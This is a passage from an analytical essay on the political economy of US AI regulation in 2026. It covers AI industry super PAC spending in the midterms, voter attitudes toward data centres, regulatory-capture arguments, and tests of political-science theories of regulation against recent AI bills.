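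The result is also weak evidence about whether such spending deters other politicians from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to them. A state legislator might conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI bill could keep her out of Congress, or that it could bring her $19 million in support. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing how many legislators sponsored strict AI bills before and after the primary, in states with and without heavy AI spending.

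The campaign hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin found that the network had reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

### The November results

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. On these figures, Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, but most of its candidates were in little danger of losing.

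Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a committee can have an 85% success rate without affecting any race.

Fairshake's results show the same problem. It claimed to have backed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks cryptocurrency committees back likely winners partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve the committees' own success rates.

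| Group | Overall record | Competitive races, or other context |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 86 of 93 won, by its own count | 10 of 18 competitive races won |
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 won, two undecided | Lost either one or three competitive general-election races, depending on the count |
| Public First | 10 of 17 won | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | All 11 targets lost | The targets were nine Republicans and one Democrat, in a strong year for Democrats |

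The last row has 11 targets but only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

Sources disagree on how many competitive general-election races Leading the Future entered. Gage counts three defeats: Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. The counts differ partly because of primary spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the network's $509,000 for Buckhout went to her primary. If primary money counts, the network can also claim a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept a closely fought seat. By any count, it entered very few general-election races where money might have changed the result. Sledge found that by 29 October only 5% of direct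 spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

Either network's effect is hard to judge, mainly because Democrats did extremely well everywhere, gaining more than 40 House seats. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, as we would expect if its money had made no difference. The same applies to the nine Republicans whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed. Guardrails Alliance also spent against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost despite his party's good year, but one race cannot show that the spending caused his defeat.

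Piper's explanation for Leading the Future's failure also looks incomplete. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, even though few voters follow cryptocurrency. Sherrod Brown, whom it had helped defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate despite $64 million in spending by the cryptocurrency industry. The Democratic wave is a simpler explanation for both networks' losses, though voters' dislike of AI may also have hurt Leading the Future.

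Candidates who win with a network's help aren't bound to support its policies. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, received about $1.1 million in support from Leading the Future and then called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules after the network had spent more than $2 million on him. Such spending may still buy access, and a network needs fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

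### Did AI decide votes?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Gage describes the question as covering AI and data centres together. The combined 56% therefore includes people who object to a data centre being built near their home as well as people who worry about frontier models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement.

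CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* gives a reason to doubt that these opinions changed many votes. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Blaze Media's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports that Kovacevich observed that AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a *New York Times*/Siena survey, and that Democrats running for governor did better if they had not supported data-centre bans. The second observation is weak evidence that supporting bans hurt candidates, because those who did so may have been running in states that were harder for Democrats to win.

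Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) takes the opposite view. It rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were AI "boosters". To show that their AI records hurt them, it would have to compare them with Republicans in similar districts who had been more sceptical of AI.

AI could have changed some results even if it decided few votes. If one voter in 50 switches candidates, the gap between the two moves by 4 percentage points. The most plausible example is South Carolina, where Graham lost even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her as "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $5.2 million supporting Graham, which also gave Andrews more material for that attack. However, Democrats won in other states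 that had long seemed out of reach, so Graham might have lost anyway.

### Why the industry is divided

The contest between the two networks is only partly the proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic that journalists often describe. Two-thirds of the outside money in Leading the Future's super PACs came from Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in many AI companies. The Brockmans gave most of the rest as individuals. OpenAI itself backed the Illinois audit law and asked California to strengthen SB 53 while its president was funding a network that opposed strict state rules.

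Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future probably would not exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. Anthropic said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups opposing regulation. Each side could therefore present its spending as a response to the other.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists offers a less flattering explanation for a company's support for regulation. Both groups wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales, but they did not have to cooperate or like each other. Politicians could help the bootleggers while truthfully saying they were answering a moral appeal.

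The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. The lead has passed between five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This competition gives established developers a motive to support rules that are expensive to follow, which could protect them from new competitors. Developers also know more about the technology than legislators do, so they can influence how a law defines the companies it covers. The institute accepts that many advocates are sincere and does not single out Anthropic.

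In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because the bill exempted smaller companies. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that after the midterms Sacks was still worried about capture by leading AI companies.

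Amodei's reply is persuasive about start-ups. Suppose that complying with a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is 50% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, 1% for a company with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Without an exemption, the rule would be a serious barrier to new companies. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the start-up in this example would avoid nearly all the cost.

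The reply does not address larger rivals. Anthropic published safety policies before any state required them, so a disclosure law cost it little, while a competitor with weaker practices would have to spend more to comply. Anthropic could gain from this difference even if every start-up were exempt. But a company that sincerely thought AI was dangerous would also adopt such policies early and want its competitors to do the same, so Anthropic's support for disclosure rules is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern.

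Better evidence would come from cases where safety and Anthropic's commercial interest conflict, such as a rule that would delay the most capable model when that model is Anthropic's. The charge would look much weaker if the company supported such a rule, and stronger if it supported strict rules only when they burdened its rivals more. Its record so far is not very informative. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 after lawmakers had removed the audit requirement, and then backed audits in Illinois that mostly check a company's own commitments.

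Internal documents could show whether Anthropic's staff considered the effect on competitors when they chose which bills to support. Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the revenue threshold to see whether the rules slow growth or discourage investment. This comparison wouldn't reveal anyone's motive, but the effect of the rules matters more to the public, because a company can support a law that makes everyone safer, or help to write one that protects it from competition, whether it is sincere or selfish.

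## Do the standard schemes fit frontier AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed laws that regulate them. This fits poorly with Wilson's scheme, which usually puts the firms that pay for a safety rule on one side and the public on the other. The table compares the predictions of Wilson, Gormley, Culpepper and May with events from 2023 to 2026. A prediction counts as met if every clear case fits it, partly met if the cases conflict, and failed if the main case went the other way.

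| Prediction | Mark | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: an entrepreneur wins a safety rule after a scandal, with few concessions | Partly met | Scott Wiener and Alex Bores each saw a bill through to law | No scandal came first, and both bills lost their audits and nine-tenths of their maximum fines |
| Wilson: developers win preemption while few voters are watching | Failed | The House passed the moratorium inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
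| Gormley: complex issues that few people notice produce narrow, technical rules | Met | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law | None among the frontier statutes |
| Gormley: on complex issues that many people notice, politicians set the aims and experts the details | Partly met | The FRONTIER Act leaves its standards to an official | California legislators set the timing of chatbot reminders themselves |
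| Culpepper: developers win while salience is low | Partly met | The same three state laws, and Nvidia's permission to sell the H200 | The moratorium, and the June 2026 controls on Anthropic |
| Culpepper: developers lose their usual advantage when salience is high | Partly met | Tighter chip rules during the Nvidia scandal | The voluntary White House agreement of September 2026 |
| May: without organised groups, officials produce a modest measure | Partly met | The June 2026 order on early access to models | The export controls that followed ten days later |
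| May: with organised groups on both sides, the result is a compromise | Partly met | SB 53, the RAISE Act, Colorado's rewrite | The moratorium's opponents got everything they asked for |

Wilson's defenders could answer that the moratorium was interest-group politics, because governors and state attorneys general were a small, organised group with much to lose. That is probably right, but they would be choosing the category after seeing the vote. Wilson was more careful, according to a political scientist who had given him information. In The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), the political scientist recalls that Wilson collected it without mentioning his theory, so his informants could not slant their answers to fit it.

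Gormley expected developers and specialists to do well together, but the two conflicted even in his one clear success. In California, the expert working group favoured outside assessment of developers, but legislators dropped the audits.

Culpepper's claim that business wins quiet contests whichever party governs has hardly been tested on frontier AI. Democratic governors signed all three state frontier laws, and the Republican bill in Utah failed after the White House intervened.

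May's *Reconsidering Policy Design* placed policies on a continuum from those without organised publics to those with them. Frontier AI has moved toward the organised end, as safety groups were few in 2023 but had a network of super PACs by 2026. May's scheme predicts a modest law at either end, so the modest state laws can't show where AI was on the continuum when they passed. Enforcement would be better evidence, since officials are likely to let a law lapse if no organised group defends it.

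Correctly predicting that an AI bill will fail in Congress is weak evidence for a theory, because almost all of them fail. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a test set for computer simulations of AI policy, counts 558 AI-related bills in federal records for the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 became law. Predicting failure for every bill would have been right 97% of the time.

### Why frontier AI is hard to sort

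Wilson's categories depend on the costs and benefits people expect, so the same law can fall into several of them. A developer with weak safety practices sees SB 53 as a cost that a few firms bear for the public's benefit, which makes it entrepreneurial politics. A free-market critic may see it as client politics, in which established firms gain protection at their customers' expense. A user who thinks safety rules will make chatbots slower or more expensive sees costs and benefits that nearly everyone shares, which makes it majoritarian politics. If we counted only the expectations of people who act on them, we couldn't use the categories to predict who will act, because we would need to know that already to classify the law.

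AI regulation is also too broad to sort as a single issue. Gormley compared whole issue areas by salience and complexity, but both vary within AI. Few people follow model audits, and judging one takes specialist knowledge, while anyone can understand a dispute about a data centre's noise. The groups involved also differ. Liability rules bring in injured people and their lawyers, while chip limits fall mainly on Nvidia and its customers.

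The industry does not act as one group either. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) divided the participants into those who trusted government to write good AI rules and those who feared that rules would stifle innovation and protect large companies. The second group included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. A British parliamentary report cited both organizations for the same warning about regulatory capture.

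Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, acknowledges that scholars, himself included, have concentrated on business associations even though individual companies increasingly act for themselves. Governments can play such companies off against each other. After the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests once harsh reforms were clearly coming, and each looked after itself. Something similar happened in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed the audit bill that trade groups criticised. The audit's cost was concentrated, as Wilson's scheme requires for entrepreneurial politics, but the firms that had to pay it did not fight it together.

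The public is divided in a different way, because many people both use AI and fear it. A rule that slowed development would make them safer but also delay products they want. If they expect a safety rule to burden them as well as benefit them, the issue becomes one of majoritarian politics, and broad opinion should decide it. Most Americans support compulsory safety standards even if they slow development, but Congress has not passed any, so classifying the issue as majoritarian also leads to a poor prediction.

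Most of the people a frontier AI rule would protect do not know that it would protect them, because the worst harms are uncertain and in the future. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that governments can subsidise, steer or restrict a technology before stable groups of winners and losers have formed. Anyone who classifies a rule at that stage has to guess who will win and lose. Chatbot laws were easier to classify because the parents of the teenagers who died already knew they had been harmed.

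Officials acting on security grounds can avoid the contest that these schemes describe. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models so quickly in June 2026 that nobody had time to organise for or against the decision. Six months earlier, Nvidia had won permission to sell the H200 in China. Each decision was an executive act on exports that affected one American company, but the outcomes were opposite. The distribution of costs and benefits therefore explains less than who had reached the officials in charge and what those officials feared.

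Salience can also change before a bill comes to a vote. Few voters were thinking about AI when Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, but the issue had become much more prominent by November, when she was revising the bill. In Gormley's terms, the bill had moved from the board room towards the operating room.

*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) argues that an issue's salience can change, because campaigners, companies and the media all try to influence it. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three election concerns, but within a few years Brexit dominated the country's politics. A scheme that classifies a bill on the day it is introduced may therefore predict the wrong kind of political contest.

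### A numerical test with eleven measures

Le and colleagues tried to predict the adoption of eleven real AI measures from public salience and cost to industry, two of the factors in these schemes. They based each measure's salience on polls about how many people worried about the harm. Deepfakes scored 0.85, scams 0.80 and bias 0.55. They judged the cost to industry themselves, as low, medium or high.

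| Group | Measures | Governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High salience (0.6 or more), low cost | Rules on election deepfakes, robocalls that use AI voices, and non-consensual AI images | 3 of 3 |
| Lower salience, high cost, favoured by experts | A frontier licence with liability, a comprehensive federal law, a binding frontier law, a facial-recognition ban, and transparency duties for general-purpose models | 1 of 5 |
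| Neither of the above | An anti-discrimination law, an executive directive on safety, and binding company commitments | 2 of 3 |

Transparency duties were the exception among the costly measures. Le and colleagues attribute their adoption to a strong regulatory culture in the jurisdiction that passed them. They conclude that measures pass when the public worries about the harm and the industry can comply cheaply.

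The figures support the part about cost slightly better than the part about worry. Predicting that a measure will pass unless its cost is high gives the right result for nine of the eleven measures, while predicting that it will pass only when salience is high gives the right result for eight. None of the eleven was both salient and costly, as a strict frontier rule proposed after a disaster would be, so they cannot show which factor prevails when the two conflict.

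Eight measures are also very few for comparing the first two groups. Governments adopted four of the eight. If salience and cost made no difference, all three measures in the top row would still be among those four about one time in 14. The researchers also chose the measures and judged their costs when the outcomes were already public, so they could easily have rated a failed measure as expensive without meaning to. Wilson's way of collecting information guarded against this.

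The coding raises other doubts. Polls about worry do not measure salience, and the label "adopted" does not show whether a law lasts. The anti-discrimination law in the list is probably Colorado's, which legislators replaced in 2026 before it had taken full effect. Le and colleagues put the test in an appendix on an earlier version of their system and do not present it as a finding of the paper.

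A larger test in the same paper raises a problem for all four schemes. The researchers had a language model whose training data end in 2021 predict whether AI measures would pass. They averaged its accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed, so guessing would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.80 when given only the measure and 0.89 when also given the events that preceded it. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86.

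Le and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure is partly a product of the collection, in which some jurisdictions have mostly successes and others mostly failures. But it fits the history of the chatbot laws, where California and Congress both responded to the same deaths and only California legislated. None of the four schemes accounts for how many people can block legislation.

### Teachers, doctors and lawyers as concentrated interests

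Small groups other than developers and chip suppliers also have much to lose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that AI threatens schools, health care, finance, law and the media, which have some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. If Congress created one regulator for frontier AI, these lobbies could all press it to slow development or make AI products less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review any output that competes with professional work. Ball calls such a regulator a "legal chokepoint". He accepts that developers might capture it too, but he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

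In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post published while SB 1047 was pending, Ball imagined how this could happen. A state creates an agency to prevent AI catastrophes. None occurs, so the staff have little to do but still have to defend their budget. Parents then begin to replace public schools with AI tutors, and the teachers' unions demand that legislators act. The tutors run on the same frontier models that the agency oversees. The agency has no authority over education, but it can re-examine the developer's safety paperwork, find its assurances inadequate and support a lawsuit. Grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

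The argument applies Olson's logic consistently and shows a weakness in how people use Wilson's scheme. A safety rule may look like entrepreneurial politics while it is a bill, then become interest-group politics once there is an agency worth lobbying. Teachers' unions, which are among the groups Ball has in mind, have already helped pay for the election campaigns in favour of AI rules, and the American Federation of Teachers supported the Senate's chatbot bill.

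It is less clear whether they would need a frontier regulator. Ball's own example of compulsory review by licensed professionals comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. A profession that can get what it wants from legislators or its own licensing board doesn't have to divert an agency that deals with catastrophic risk.

These sectors also don't always want to restrict AI. Hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools use it, and Colorado's new law gives many of them lighter duties. Doctors and hospital managers may want opposite things from the same regulator.

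The risk also depends on how much freedom the regulator has. The frontier laws in California and Illinois rely on the attorney general and mostly hold developers to commitments they have published, so teachers or lawyers could make little use of them. New York's new office can write further reporting rules, so it is somewhat more exposed. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are far broader, but the bill limits them to an imminent catastrophic risk, so a court could stop an official who used them against an AI homework tutor. Ball's worry would be most serious for an agency that licensed models under a vague standard such as "the public interest".

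A reader of the newsletter post replied that having no agency could be worse. After a scandal, politicians with no existing regulator to turn to would write new rules in a hurry, and the same lobbies would be ready to influence them.

Ball would instead let the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers could volunteer for this oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits over users' misconduct. Teachers' unions would then have no single body to capture. But a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick the most lenient one. Ball recognises this danger and proposes safeguards, so the government would still have to supervise the certifiers, and lobbies could pressure it.

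No profession is yet known to have turned a frontier AI law against developers. Ball's view would gain support if a regulator extended its demands into a field such as education or law after that profession lobbied for it, and without any new evidence of catastrophic risk.

### Two ways to repair the schemes

One fix is to ask Wilson's questions about gains and costs separately for each instrument. The table does this and includes inferences about what to expect in 2027.

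| Instrument | Who gains and who pays | Category | Expectation for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and compliance audits | The public gains, and a few developers pay a little | Entrepreneurial, with weak opposition | More states copy the existing laws |
| Liability for harm | Injured people and their lawyers gain, and developers and insurers pay | Interest-group | Stalemate on frontier models, but progress on chatbots, where victims can testify |
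| Chip export limits | The public gains if China's military is weaker, and Nvidia and its customers pay | Entrepreneurial | Congress passes a limited restriction if its sponsors can attach it to a defence bill |
| Data-centre permits | Neighbours gain, and developers and builders pay | Interest-group, at local level | More local limits, with results that vary from town to town |
| Preemption | Developers gain, and state officials lose powers | Interest-group | No broad preemption, and at most a version that leaves stricter state laws standing |

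The other repair is for researchers to record how many people were following the issue when officials decided, and whether attention was rising or falling, instead of giving the proposal a permanent category. This resembles Peltzman's model, in which the terms of regulation shift in the public's favour as voters become more attentive.

On this view, bills using different instruments should become stricter or weaker together as public attention rises and falls. Attention is high after the elections, and the new Congress can hold hearings from January, so drafts on audits, liability and chips should all become stricter in early 2027. If people lose interest by the summer, any bill that has not passed should become narrower or stall. A serious incident would start the process again.

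Le and colleagues ran simulations that illustrate what each repair assumes. They had a language model play the stakeholders and estimate the chance that a government would adopt a frontier training licence or a much lighter duty to report large training runs. In normal times, it gave the licence 8% and the reporting duty 18%. After an imagined attack on the electricity grid, both rose to 82%, as if attention had made the choice of instrument irrelevant. In a shrinking economy with no attack, the licence stayed at 8% while the reporting duty rose to 72%, so the choice mattered a great deal. These are a model's guesses about invented situations, and Le and colleagues do not offer them as forecasts.

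Events in late 2026 support sorting by instrument. In November, voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres while the frontier bills in Congress did not advance, even though national attention to AI was the same for both. The history of preemption supports the other repair, because the terms offered to developers kept getting worse while the instrument stayed the same. But new state laws and the Democrats' victory also weakened the developers' position, so greater attention is only one possible reason for the worse terms.

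Public attention also fails to explain some outcomes, since business sometimes wins highly publicized fights. Morgan and Ibsen cite a campaign in which German banks got looser capital rules by persuading other companies and trade unions that strict ones would reduce lending to smaller firms. A researcher would have to record which groups the industry had won over as well as how many people were following the issue.

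Sorting by instrument is the better starting point, mainly because a researcher can do it from a bill's text before anyone votes. Attention is worth adding only if the researcher fixes the measure in advance, such as the share of voters who name AI among their top two issues in a regular poll. If that share falls by half during 2027, we can test the two repairs against each other. Instruments matter more if towns keep restricting data centres while frontier bills stall, and attention matters more if both kinds of proposal fade together.

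Congress is a poor place to test this, because President Trump can veto a bill regardless of how much public attention it gets. State legislatures will provide more cases. Le and colleagues have also recorded dated predictions for 68 pending measures, which they plan to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most of the measures will probably fail, so the informative ones will be any that the system predicted would pass.
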